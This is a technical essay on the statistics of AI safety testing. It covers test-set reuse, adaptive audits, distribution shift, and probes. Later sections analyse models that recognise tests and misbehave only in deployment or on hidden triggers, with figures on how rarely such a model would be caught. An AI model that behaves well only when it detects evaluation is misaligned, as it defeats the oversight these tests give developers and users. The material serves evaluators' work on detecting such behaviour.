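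Now suppose that the test set is hidden and the evaluator hears one bit about each hypothesis before choosing the next. There is one possible opening hypothesis, two possible successors (one for each value of the bit), four after that, and so on. The resulting decision tree contains $2^{1000}-1$ hypotheses, and the evaluator could in principle write them all down before running any queries. Applying the same sum to the whole tree gives

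$$n = \frac{m\ln 2 + \ln(2/\eta)}{2\varepsilon^2} \approx 139{,}000.$$

The evaluator could also run fresh queries for every hypothesis. Each one then needs 2,120 queries to keep its own error probability at $\eta/1{,}000$.

| Hypotheses | Queries that are enough |
|---|---|
| One, fixed in advance | 738 |
| 1,000, fixed in advance | 2,120 |
| 1,000, chosen adaptively from one-bit feedback on one reused set | about 139,000 |
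| 1,000, chosen adaptively, with fresh queries for each | 2.12 million |

All four counts use a bound that is tightest near a failure rate of 50%, so low rates would need fewer queries. Still, 139,000 isn't far more than necessary, because with fewer than about 40,000 queries, the combined router's measured failure rate is typically more than five points too low. The count also rises if the evaluator is told each rate to the nearest percentage point. There are then 101 possible replies instead of two, and the same argument gives about 920,000 queries.

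The number of times that results influence a choice can matter more than the number of hypotheses. In the router example, results influence a choice only once, just before the last hypothesis, so 2,120 requests for the random routers and another 2,120 for the combined router would be enough.

Evaluators who test for several dangerous capabilities usually fix the list in advance. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive two corrections for this case, one of which, dividing $\eta$ by $m$, is called the Bonferroni correction. Whether evaluators need a correction depends on what they are claiming. Suppose ten capabilities are each present at a rate of exactly 1%, and the evaluator clears each one after 299 trials without a success. The chance of wrongly clearing at least one is 40%, and reducing it to 5% takes 528 trials per capability. But an evaluator who releases the model only if all ten tests clear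 it can keep to 299, because a model with a dangerous capability can be released only if the test for that capability wrongly clears it.

### Hiding the test set behind noise

Adding random noise to the reported rates makes reuse cheaper, although it makes each answer less precise. In the router example, a random router's measured rate typically differs from 50% by about $1/(2\sqrt n)$, and the developer exploits the direction of the difference. Noise with a much larger standard deviation $s$ mostly hides that direction. The combined router's measured failure rate is then

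$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{\frac{2m}{\pi n}}\right)\ \text{without noise, and about}\ \ \Phi\!\left(-\frac{1}{2ns}\sqrt{\frac{2m}{\pi}}\right)\ \text{with it},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. To keep the error constant without noise, $n$ has to grow in proportion to $m$. With noise, it only has to grow in proportion to $\sqrt m$. For example, with 40,000 requests and noise of one percentage point, the error falls from 5 points to 1.2.

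Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, prove that this works against every way of choosing hypotheses. The noise makes the answers differentially private, which means that replacing any one query in the test set barely changes the probability of any sequence of answers. The next hypothesis depends on the test set only through those answers, so it can't be tailored to particular queries either. The measured rates therefore stay close to the true ones, provided that $n$ is at least of order

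$$\frac{\sqrt m\,(\ln m)^{3/2}}{\varepsilon^{5/2}}.$$

Ignoring constants, this is about a million queries for 1,000 hypotheses at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. That is half as many as fresh data would take, but far more than the 139,000 for one-bit feedback. The advantage over fresh data grows with the number of hypotheses. For a million, the formula gives 92 million queries, while fresh data would take 3.5 billion. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) tightens the bound.

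No computationally efficient method can do much better. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, prove that no such method stays accurate for more than roughly $n^3$ adaptively chosen hypotheses. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lower the limit to order $n^2$, which matches the square root up to logarithmic factors.

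In these proofs, the analyst knows the distribution but not which queries the test set contains. Carefully designed hypotheses reveal the hidden queries one by one, and the analyst then constructs a hypothesis that is true of those queries but false in general. Both proofs rely on a standard cryptographic assumption, and the number of possible inputs must grow faster than any power of $n$, which is surely the case for text prompts. For inputs with on the order of $n^2$ bits, Steinke and Ullman's limit also holds without the cryptographic assumption, even for methods with unlimited computing power. (These papers and *The Ladder* have all appeared at peer-reviewed conferences.)

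An ordinary developer has no reason to reconstruct a test set in this way. The hardness results limit what an evaluator can guarantee about a reused test, but they give little indication of how much ordinary use damages it.

### Leaderboards that report only records

A competition needs an accurate score only for the best submission so far. Blum and Hardt use this in a method called the Ladder. The leaderboard publishes a new, rounded score only if it beats the previous record by a set margin, and otherwise it repeats the old record. With a margin of 0.05, the record can improve at most about twenty times, however many models people submit, so the decision tree has far fewer branches.

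The bound for the Ladder requires about 350,000 test inputs for 1,000 submissions to keep the record within five points of the truth with 95% probability, using a margin of one sixtieth. This is more than the one-bit count, but for a million submissions the Ladder's requirement rises only to about 540,000, while the one-bit count reaches 139 million. In a simulated attack on 4,000 test labels, a standard leaderboard's scores became strongly biased, while the Ladder's stayed within the range expected by chance.

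The method is less effective if one participant holds many accounts, each with its own record. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of inputs needed then grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

A safety evaluation rarely has a single best score to track, because a model can improve on one kind of harm while getting worse on another. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026, preprint) studies leaderboards on which users may weight several criteria as they like. For any fixed number of criteria, the test set still only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But if the number of criteria grows with that logarithm, the test set again has to grow with the square root of the number of submissions. With many criteria, a long series of submissions can each be the best under some weighting, and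 each new best score reveals a little more about the test set.

They also attacked snapshots of four language-model benchmarks, using random routers between two models, much as in the example above. In one version, the attacker saw a submission's overall score only if it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a router's task scores only if no earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. In the table, the gap is the 90th percentile of the largest difference between scores on the reused and held-out data. A false winner is one that came first on the reused data but not on the held-out data.

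| Benchmark | Gap, one score | Gap, task scores | False winners, one score | False winners, task scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 points | 6.4 points | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 points | 10.5 points | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 points | 4.6 points | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM | 3.5 points | 11.9 points | 61% | 100% |

The attacker made 2,048 submissions to LiveBench and 32,768 to each of the other benchmarks. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often ordinary development encounters this weakness.

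### How much reuse has distorted real benchmarks

So far, the measured damage has mostly been mild. Allouah and Duchi cite a study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. On new test sets built for two image benchmarks, accuracy fell by 3–15% for CIFAR-10 and 11–14% for ImageNet, but the ranking of models stayed largely the same. In a 2026 preprint, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert attribute most of these drops to differences between the old and new data.

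They also measured the effect of reusing a test set directly by training 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run, they tried 30 random training configurations and compared the one that scored best on a separate validation set with the one that scored best on the test set. Choosing on the test set gained nothing in 48% of the runs on CIFAR-10 and 13% of those on MRPC, a paraphrase-detection task. The average gain was significant, but for 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark it was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Rankings barely changed when all the models were tuned the same way.

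This result is less reassuring than it looks because the experiment didn't include developers who design each new model after studying how the last one scored. It used 30 random configurations, which are in effect a list fixed in advance. In theory, choosing the best from such a list raises the number of queries needed only slightly, in proportion to the logarithm of the list's length.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a preprint on AI agents that do machine-learning research, discusses estimating the damage in such cases by counting the bits needed to describe a model to a referee who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. As the sum over the decision tree shows, the number of queries needed grows with this count. If 100 bits are enough for the description, there are at most $2^{100}$ possible models, and about 14,600 queries keep all their measured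 rates within five points of the true rates.

Stable rankings are also less useful for deciding whether a model is safe than for choosing a product. If a model passes only when its failure rate is below 1%, the evaluator needs an accurate estimate of that rate, but a test can rank every model correctly and still understate how often each one fails.

### Betting against the model

An evaluator who can run fresh queries can change direction at any point without having to correct for every branch of a decision tree. To test a hypothesis, the evaluator starts with one unit of play money and bets on each answer before seeing it, at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if the hypothesis were true. If the money grows a great deal, the hypothesis is probably false.

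An e-process for a hypothesis is a sequence of non-negative numbers $E_0, E_1, E_2,\dots$, each computed from the answers so far. If the hypothesis is true, the expected value of the e-process at any stopping time is at most 1, so the evaluator may use any stopping rule that doesn't depend on future answers.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the model fails on at most 15% of requests in every sizeable group. The evaluator picks a group, draws a request from it at random and bets that the failure rate is 50%. A failure multiplies the money by $0.5/0.15 = 3.33$, and a pass multiplies it by $0.5/0.85 = 0.59$. If the true rate in that group is $p$, the expected multiplier is

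$$p\cdot\frac{0.5}{0.15} + (1-p)\cdot\frac{0.5}{0.85},$$

which is exactly 1 at $p = 0.15$ and lower for smaller $p$. This holds for whichever group the evaluator picks next, so moving on to a suspicious group doesn't create an unfair advantage.

The evaluator rejects the hypothesis if the money ever reaches $1/\eta$, or 20 for $\eta = 0.05$. If the hypothesis is true and betting stops as soon as the money reaches that level, the expected final amount is at most 1. Since the amount is at least 20 whenever the evaluator rejects, the probability of rejecting a true hypothesis is at most 1 in 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. Checking an ordinary p-value after every answer doesn't limit false rejections this way, because the p-value will eventually look significant even if the hypothesis is true.

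If the model fails on half the requests in some group, and the evaluator tests that group from the start, about nine queries are enough on average. The arithmetic is the same as in Wald's test, except that the evaluator can switch groups between queries.

Betting also helps an evaluator who wants to show that a capability is absent without committing to a test length. To rule out a rate of 1% or more, the evaluator can bet that the true rate is 0.1%. This takes 332 trials if none succeed, 587 if one does, and 842 if two do. The fixed tests described earlier take 299, 473 and 628 trials, respectively.

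### An audit that can change direction

The preprint *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) builds a complete audit on this idea. It defines a failure mode as a group of requests that makes up at least a chosen share of all requests (5% in the experiments) and on which the model scores below a chosen threshold. The auditor makes two bets, one against the hypothesis that the model has no failure mode, and one against the hypothesis that the auditor has found a failure mode and keeps sampling from it. The model passes if the auditor wins the second bet.

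They prove that no valid test can usefully reject the second hypothesis before an exploration period ends, because the auditor might still find a failure mode later in that period. The two hypotheses can't both be true, so the audit needs no correction for testing both.

One experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions from the benchmark GPQA, with simulated scores. The simulated model was at least 85% accurate in biology and physics and, in most versions, worse in chemistry. An automated auditor, which could score at most 250 answers, used earlier scores to predict which questions the model would get wrong. Over 100 repetitions of each setting, it detected the weakness much more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan, which frequently passed the flawed model. An auditor that already knew which subject was weak needed 15 to 25 answers. The best betting scheme estimated the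 failure rate from the scores as they came in and spread its bets over the different times at which the auditor might find the weakness.

A second experiment used real scores from a language-model system that extracts social information from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and 11 categories fell below the 83% threshold. The auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being given category labels. Among the schemes that used the adaptive auditor, the one that had done best in the simulation again detected the failure most often, and it used the fewest notes.

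None of the methods reported a failure mode in the simulated model that had none, but this was an easy case because that model was at least 85% accurate on every kind of question. The guarantee assumes that the auditor draws at random from a group covering at least 5% of requests, but the auditor described in the appendix picks the question with the lowest predicted accuracy. On real questions, that auditor might win its bets on a cluster of failures that covers much less than 5% of requests.

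Zhou and colleagues prove that passing is equivalent to having no failure mode only as the exploration period grows toward infinity, and only if the auditor would eventually find any failure mode that exists.

### A model that is patched and retested

Developers usually respond to a failed test by patching the model and testing it again. Each patched version is a new model, so each retest checks a new hypothesis that depends on earlier results. If the developers saw the prompts on which the model failed, they can patch exactly those failures. Passing the same prompts is then weak evidence that the model is safe on others, so each version needs new queries.

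Testing each version on fresh queries isn't enough if there are many versions. Suppose the patches don't help and every version still fails on 0.1% of requests. Each version then has a 5% chance of getting through a test of 2,995 queries without a failure, and the chance that at least one of twenty versions passes is 64%.

The evaluator can prevent this by allowing smaller and smaller error probabilities. If version $j$ gets

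$$\eta_j = \frac{\eta}{j(j+1)},$$

the probabilities add up to exactly $\eta$ over an unlimited series of versions. The table shows how many queries this takes for an unsafe failure rate of 0.1% and $\eta = 0.05$, with no failures allowed.

| Version | Allowed probability of a miss | Fresh queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 3,688 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 7,693 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 12,210 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 16,804 |

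The thousandth version needs less than six times as many queries as a single test because the count grows only with the logarithm of $j$. Testing all 1,000 versions takes about 14.8 million queries, compared with 3.0 million without the correction.

Allowing a few failures in the test also matters more for later versions. If the test allows no failures, a version that fails once in 100,000 requests passes 97% of the time with 2,995 queries but only 85% of the time with 16,804.

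### Scrivens's limit for self-improving systems

In the preprint *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) claims that no such arrangement can work indefinitely for an AI system that keeps modifying itself. A gate accepts or rejects each proposed modification. Scrivens requires the probabilities of accepting an unsafe modification to have a finite sum, and the probabilities of accepting a safe one to have an infinite sum so that improvement never stops. The main theorem is that a gate based on classification can't meet both requirements.

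The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The gate sees only certain features of a modification, and safe and unsafe modifications overlap in those features.
- The overlap stays the same at every step, or at least never shrinks below a fixed level.
- The allowed probability of accepting an unsafe modification falls at least as fast as $1/j^a$ for some $a > 1$. Scrivens concedes that a schedule such as $1/(j\ln^2 j)$ can escape the theorem.

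Under these conditions, Hölder's inequality bounds the probability of accepting a safe modification by a constant times a power of the probability of accepting an unsafe one. If the probabilities of accepting unsafe modifications shrink quickly enough to satisfy the third assumption, the probabilities of accepting safe ones also have a finite sum.

Scrivens also gives a limit for a finite number of steps. Suppose the gate uses a normally distributed score whose averages for safe and unsafe modifications are one standard deviation apart. If the probabilities of accepting an unsafe modification add up to 1 over a million steps, the probabilities of accepting a safe one add up to at most 87. Scrivens says this limit doesn't assume that the overlap stays the same, but the proof uses the same trade-off between the two kinds of error at every step.

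That assumption no longer holds if the evaluator runs more queries. If the score is an average over independent queries, running 23 times as many per modification increases the separation from one standard deviation to about 4.75. The gate can then accept half of all safe modifications within the same risk budget, or about 500,000 instead of 87. For an unlimited series, letting the number of queries per modification grow with the logarithm of $j$ is enough, as in the table above.

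More queries can't reduce the overlap if safe and unsafe modifications have no gap between their failure rates, or if the judge consistently misses some kinds of harm. Scrivens's theorem is a serious warning about tests with this limit.

Scrivens proposes formal verification as the way around the theorem. The example gate accepts any modification whose parameters stay close enough to those of a known safe model to guarantee that behaviour can't change too much. This gate is also a classifier, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because it uses the full parameters. In Scrivens's setup, these determine exactly whether a modification is safe, so safe and unsafe modifications don't overlap. The theorem therefore limits gates that rely on overlapping features, and doesn't show that all classification must fail.

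The example gate also allows less improvement than the infinite sum suggests, because every accepted modification must stay close to the original model. In a demonstration on the small language model GPT-2, all 50 modifications tested inside the permitted distance counted as safe, meaning only that the model's ability to predict text had not become much worse. The permitted distance itself relied on an estimate of how quickly behaviour changes as the model is modified.

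## When testing conditions differ from deployment

A failure rate describes a model's behaviour on one distribution of inputs, and test inputs rarely follow the same distribution as inputs in deployment. Suppose a model fails whenever a request contains a trigger, such as the name of a particular software tool, and never otherwise. The trigger appears in 0.1% of test queries but in 50% of real requests. An evaluator then needs 2,995 test queries to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, though five real requests would be enough.

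### Reweighting the test results

An evaluator who knows how common each kind of input is in both places can still estimate the deployment failure rate from test results. Let $q(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in the test and $d(x)$ its probability in deployment. Importance weighting counts the result on each input $w(x) = d(x)/q(x)$ times:

$$\text{estimated deployment failure rate} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,F_i,$$

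where $F_i$ is 1 if query $i$ fails and 0 if it passes. In the example, a trigger query counts 500 times and any other query about half a time. The weights undo the difference between the two distributions, so the estimate is right on average.

The drawback is noise, because a few heavily weighted results dominate the sum. The average squared weight is

$$\sum_x \frac{d(x)^2}{q(x)} = 1 + \chi^2(d\|q), \qquad \chi^2(d\|q) = \sum_x \frac{(d(x)-q(x))^2}{q(x)}.$$

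This is the same $\chi^2$ divergence as in the section on Fano's inequality, but here it compares two distributions of inputs. A weighted result has a variance of at most $1+\chi^2$, while an unweighted one has a variance of at most 1, so the number of queries that guarantees a given accuracy grows by the factor $1+\chi^2$. For the trigger, the factor is

$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.001} + \frac{0.5^2}{0.999} \approx 250.$$

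The factor compares two upper bounds, so the actual increase in queries can be larger. Estimating this model's deployment failure rate with a standard deviation of five percentage points takes 100 real requests or 99,900 test queries. Only about 100 of those test queries contain the trigger, and they provide almost all of the precision.

The average weight can show that a test is too small before anyone looks at the scores. It should be 1, but a test of 1,000 queries has a 37% chance of containing no trigger, in which case the average is only 0.5. If some inputs occur in deployment but never in the test, $\chi^2$ is infinite and reweighting can't correct for them.

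An evaluator who knows the weights can usually do better by changing the test. If a quarter of the test queries contain the trigger, the factor falls from 250 to 1.33. The factor is also 1.33 for a deployment setting where only 0.1% of requests contain the trigger, so the same set of queries gives good estimates for both settings.

More often, the evaluator doesn't know the trigger and can only say that no kind of input is more than $W$ times as common in deployment as in the test. The deployment failure rate is then at most $W$ times the test failure rate. To rule out a deployment rate of $p$, the evaluator has to rule out a test rate of $p/W$, which takes about $W\ln(1/\eta)/p$ queries without a failure. For $W = 500$, $p = 0.1\%$ and $\eta = 0.05$, that is about 1.5 million queries.

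### One test for many deployment settings

Developers often release a model into many settings, such as hospitals, schools and law firms, each with its own distribution of requests. Suppose there are $M$ settings and the evaluator estimates the failure rate in each to within $\varepsilon = \Delta/2$, where $\Delta$ is again the gap between failure rates that the evaluator could distinguish. If the settings have no inputs in common, a query from one gives no information about the others. The minimum number of queries is then of order $M/\Delta^2$ for failure rates near 50%, by the argument that Wu and colleagues use for $K$ separate prompts.

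If the settings overlap, one query can count towards several of them. Wu and colleagues measure the overlap with the $\chi^2$-radius,

$$V = \min_q\,\max_i\,\chi^2(d_i\|q),$$

where $d_i$ is the distribution of requests in setting $i$. To find it, one looks for the single test distribution that does best on the setting it covers worst. They prove that a number of queries of order

$$\frac{(1+V)\ln(M/\eta)}{\Delta^2}$$

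is enough for all $M$ settings together:

1. Draw all the queries from the best $q$, and use the same answers to compute weighted results for every setting.
2. Divide the queries into blocks of $8(1+V)/\varepsilon^2$. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an average strays far from its mean, a block's estimate for a given setting is off by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most 1/8.
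3. Take the median of the block estimates. A single huge weight can ruin one block but not the median, which is off only if at least half of the blocks are. The probability of this falls exponentially with the number of blocks.
4. Use enough blocks, a number proportional to $\ln(M/\eta)$, to bring this probability down to $\eta/M$ per setting. The chance of an error in any setting is then at most $\eta$.

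Suppose there are 100 settings, and each draws its requests uniformly from its own half of a common pool of prompts. If the test draws uniformly from the whole pool, every weight is 0 or 2, and $\chi^2 = 1$ for every setting. Because the weights are at most 2, the evaluator can skip the blocks and use Hoeffding's inequality. For $\varepsilon = \eta = 0.05$, 6,636 queries cover all 100 settings, while separate tests would take 165,900. If the settings didn't overlap, the best $q$ would be an even mixture of them, $1+V$ would equal $M$, and sharing queries would not reduce the total.

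The method also works for infinitely many settings if a finite list of distributions comes close to all of them. Suppose a conversation has 100 user messages, each drawn from a pool of hostile messages with probability $p$ and from a pool of ordinary ones otherwise, where $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1 depending on the setting. A grid of about 4,000 values of $p$ comes within a total variation distance of 0.025 of every setting, which is close enough for $\varepsilon = 0.05$. For these settings the factor $1+V$ is at most about 13, whereas 4,000 unrelated settings would multiply the number of queries by 4,000. The factor grows only with the square root of the length of the conversation.

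Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound for tests that draw queries independently from a fixed $q$. Let $S$ be the largest value of $1+\chi^2(d_i\|q)$ over the settings. If no weight exceeds a small constant times $S/\varepsilon$, the test needs at least on the order of $S/\Delta^2$ queries. The proof compares two models that fail on input $x$ with probability $\tfrac12 \pm \varepsilon\,w(x)/S$, so they differ most on the inputs that the test undersamples.

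With the trigger and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, one of these models fails on 60% of trigger queries and the other on 40%, and both fail on almost exactly 50% of other queries. In deployment, their failure rates are 55% and 45%. Telling them apart with both error probabilities at 5% takes an average of at least 32,700 test queries, compared with about 65 real requests.

The condition on the weights excludes settings in which $\chi^2$ is large for a harmless reason. Suppose one kind of request makes up 0.5% of deployment but only one in eight million test queries. That alone raises $\chi^2$ to about 200. But these requests can change the deployment failure rate by at most half a percentage point, so an evaluator who wants to estimate that rate to within five points can ignore them. Wu and colleagues think that a lower bound in terms of $\chi^2$ needs some such condition, and suggest looking for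 a truncated version of the radius instead.

### What a clean test leaves open

An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger can't reweight the test results, but may still have to estimate the deployment failure rate. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a safe or an unsafe model is running. The safe model never fails, and the unsafe model fails at rate $p$ in the test and rate $\Delta$ in deployment.

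The earlier bound for scattered failures carries over, except that the two possible deployment rates are now 0 and $\Delta$ instead of 0 and $p$. The average error is at least

$$\frac{\Delta}{2}\,(1-p)^n.$$

The standard form of Le Cam's method for estimates gives the weaker bound $\tfrac{\Delta}{4}(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.1\%$, $\Delta = 50\%$ and 1,000 queries, the average error is at least 9.2 percentage points, but the standard form only proves that it is at least 4.6.

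The test failure rate $p$ determines how quickly testing reduces the error, and $\Delta$ determines how large the error is before testing. If deployment had the same inputs as the test, $\Delta$ would also be 0.1%, and the bound after 1,000 queries would be only 0.018 percentage points.

### Models that recognise tests

An unsafe model can fail less often in a test than in deployment if it detects that it is being tested. Suppose it fails on a share $p$ of ordinary requests, but detects a share $a$ of test queries and answers those safely. Its failure rate in the test is $p(1-a)$, so the number of queries needed to see a failure grows by a factor of $1/(1-a)$. For $p = 0.1\%$, that number rises from 2,995 to about 6,000 if the model detects half of the test queries, and to about 30,000 if it detects 90%.

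The number of queries needed rises more steeply when safe models also fail often. Recognising a fraction $a$ of the queries as tests shrinks the gap between the models' failure rates from $\Delta$ to $(1-a)\Delta$. For failure rates near 50%, the number of queries needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so recognising half of the queries quadruples it.

Both calculations assume that the model recognises dangerous queries as tests no more often than harmless ones. Recognition changes the result only on queries the model would otherwise fail. If those make up 1% of the test, a model that recognises all of them shows no failures, even if it recognises none of the other 99%.

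The calculations also assume that the model's chance of recognising one query as a test doesn't depend on whether it recognises the others. If all the queries share a format that reveals the test, the model probably recognises either all of them or none. If there is a 30% chance that it recognises them all, the evaluator has at least a 30% chance of missing the unsafe model, however many queries they run.

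If the model recognises every test query, safe and unsafe models produce transcripts with the same distribution. The total variation distance between the two distributions is then zero for every $n$, so the false-alarm and miss probabilities add up to at least 1.

Statisticians call a property non-identifiable if models that differ in it produce the same distribution of data. For safety tests, a non-identifiability theorem follows from three assumptions:

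- The evaluator sees the model's behaviour only in a limited set of test conversations.
- The class of possible models includes some whose behaviour depends on a signal correlated with being tested.
- Two models in the class behave identically in the test conversations, for every value of the signal that occurs there, but differently in other conversations.

The theorem is that no rule based on the transcripts can tell those two models apart. The proof is that a transcript's probability is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's inputs and the model's answers, and every factor is the same for both models.

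The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption. It follows immediately once there are two such models, and the second assumption only explains how they could arise. The theorem doesn't show that training produces such models. Testing is still useful, since it can expose any model that fails a test, but an evaluator who wants to rule out a model that behaves well only in tests needs evidence from outside the transcripts.

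How much a model's behaviour can change between testing and deployment also depends on how much the inputs differ. By the data processing inequality, the model's failure rates in the two settings can differ by at most the total variation distance between the two input distributions. Making tests more realistic therefore limits the possible gap in failure rates, even for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

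### How often models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from AISI and the research programme LASR Labs, measured how well 12 models distinguish tests from real use. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The researchers asked each model up to five questions about each transcript's origin and used the share of "test" answers as a score.

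They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random test transcript gets a higher score than a random real one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of three commercial model families the newest model did best. For comparison, Li and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark where the highest score among nine models was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts.

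The share $a$ in the formulas above depends on how cautious the model is as well as on the AUROC. The table shows what a model could achieve if it misbehaved only in the conversations that looked least like tests, assuming that the scores for tests and for real use follow normal distributions with equal spread.

| AUROC | Misbehaves in real use | Misbehaves in tests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 50% | 16% | 3.1 |
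| 0.76 | 10% | 1.1% | 8.9 |
| 0.89 | 50% | 4.1% | 12 |
| 0.89 | 10% | 0.13% | 78 |

A cautious model at the top of the measured range could misbehave in one in ten real conversations and still pass most tests of ordinary size. A 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once would require about 2,340 test conversations, compared with 29 real ones.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on how well models recognise tests unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. But the bound holds only if the models answer honestly and the questions elicit their full ability. Using a fixed set of questions from earlier work lowered the AUROC by as much as 0.08 for some models, so Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model.

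Some of the clues may also be unrelated to testing. In a separate experiment on real conversations, which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores, and every judge rated transcripts by Claude models as more like real use than those by other models. The real conversations came from public sources, so a provider's own traffic might be easier or harder to recognise.

Evaluators can build more realistic tests by taking a real conversation, removing the last answer and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues removed up to nine messages, but transcripts from different model families still differed. They recommend using conversations from the same family as the model under test. This isn't possible for a new family before its release, so they also propose a statistical correction.

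Other measurements look for signs of recognition that appear without a question. Li and colleagues cite two from 2025:

- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned evaluations in up to a third of its runs in which the model schemed.
- Anthropic reported that such mentions rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

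A model can often suspect that it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's report that this model mentioned tests less than its predecessor did, although further analysis suggested that it could often tell them from real use. *Evaluation Awareness* summarises an analysis of internal activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer) in Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. The analysis suggested that in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, the model considered that it might be in a test.

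Anthropic's summaries are less precise for later models. The company found only modest effects on behaviour in Opus 4.8, reported that Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models did, and called the rates for Mythos 5 "significant, and not always verbalized".

Using 29% for $a$ would multiply the number of queries by 1.4, and using 80% would multiply it by 5. Neither figure belongs in the formula, because a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. The 29% could also be too low for the queries an unsafe model would be most likely to fail, which are probably the extreme scenarios. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, Mythos Preview clearly mentioned testing mainly in the most extreme scenarios and in those designed to suggest a test.

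### Looking inside the model

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Suppose a probe flags inputs on which a hidden trigger is active. Its sensitivity $s$ is the share of triggered inputs that it flags, and its specificity $r$ is the share of other inputs that it leaves unflagged. Its quality, $\gamma = s + r - 1$, is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for a useless one. If a share $t$ of inputs contains the trigger, the probe flags a share

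$$\gamma t + (1-r),$$

so an evaluator who knows $s$ and $r$ can work out how common the trigger is.

It is tempting to build an estimate of the deployment failure rate from this. The evaluator would estimate the trigger's frequency from deployment samples and the failure rates with and without the trigger from test samples, and then combine them. Bounding each part with Hoeffding's inequality leads to a requirement of

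$$\frac{18}{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples of each kind, or about 61,700 test samples and 61,700 deployment samples for $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = \eta = 0.05$. But if people can score answers from deployment, averaging 738 of those scores gives the same accuracy without a probe.

The requirement also relies on a faulty correction. Let $\ell_1$ be the failure rate on triggered inputs and $\ell_0$ the rate on all others. Flagged inputs are a mixture of both kinds, and the correction estimates $\ell_1$ as

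$$\frac{r\cdot(\text{failure rate on flagged inputs}) - (1-r)\cdot(\text{failure rate on unflagged inputs})}{\gamma}.$$

With $t = 0.1$ and $s = r = 0.8$, this averages $0.40\,\ell_1 + 0.60\,\ell_0$ instead of $\ell_1$. A model that always fails on triggered inputs and never fails on others would appear to fail on only 40% of triggered inputs.

The formula treats the chance that the probe flags a triggered input as if it were the chance that a flagged input is triggered. The probe flags 80% of triggered inputs, but out of 100 inputs it flags 26, and only 8 of those contain the trigger, or 31%. An evaluator can solve for $\ell_1$ with the right shares, but the result is very sensitive to noise when triggers are rare. If triggers make up 0.1% of inputs, any error in the measured rate on flagged inputs produces an error about 270 times as large in $\ell_1$. The requirement of 61,700 samples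 does not account for this.

When people have already scored the answers, even a correct version does not improve the overall estimate, because the estimates for flagged and unflagged inputs, weighted by how common each is, add up to the average of all the scores.

Probes are more useful for deciding which answers people should read. Suppose a model always fails on a trigger that appears in 0.1% of real traffic, and a probe flags 90% of inputs with the trigger and 1% of the rest. About one flagged input in twelve then contains the trigger, so reading the answers to 35 flagged inputs gives a 95% chance of finding a failure. The probe has to process about 3,200 inputs to flag those 35, but without it people would have to read 2,995 answers for the same chance.

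Evaluators with access to models' internals can also distinguish models with identical transcripts, if their activations differ. Li and colleagues cite work in which simple probes detected evaluation awareness in the open model Llama-3.3-70B, and other work in which changing the activations linked to this awareness changed how models behaved on safety tests. An evaluator can therefore run the same queries twice, once normally and once with those activations suppressed. If the model fails more often the second time, its good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test, although the intervention could also have damaged the model in some other way.

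Finding no change after suppressing a signal is weaker evidence than finding one, because the model may use a signal that the evaluator didn't suppress. Training a probe for a hidden trigger and measuring its accuracy also normally require examples of triggered inputs, which an evaluator with a clean transcript doesn't have. Cryptography can hide a trigger even from an evaluator who has all the model's weights.

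### Extrapolating to rare failures

A model that answers a billion requests can fail many times even if its failure rate is too low for any affordable test to detect. To estimate such a low rate, evaluators need more information from each query than whether the model passed or failed.

Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model responds to it with a specified behaviour. For a specific harmful answer, one can calculate this from the model's output probabilities, even if the answer is too rare to show up in samples. They found that the largest elicitation probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, and used this to forecast behaviour at up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested.

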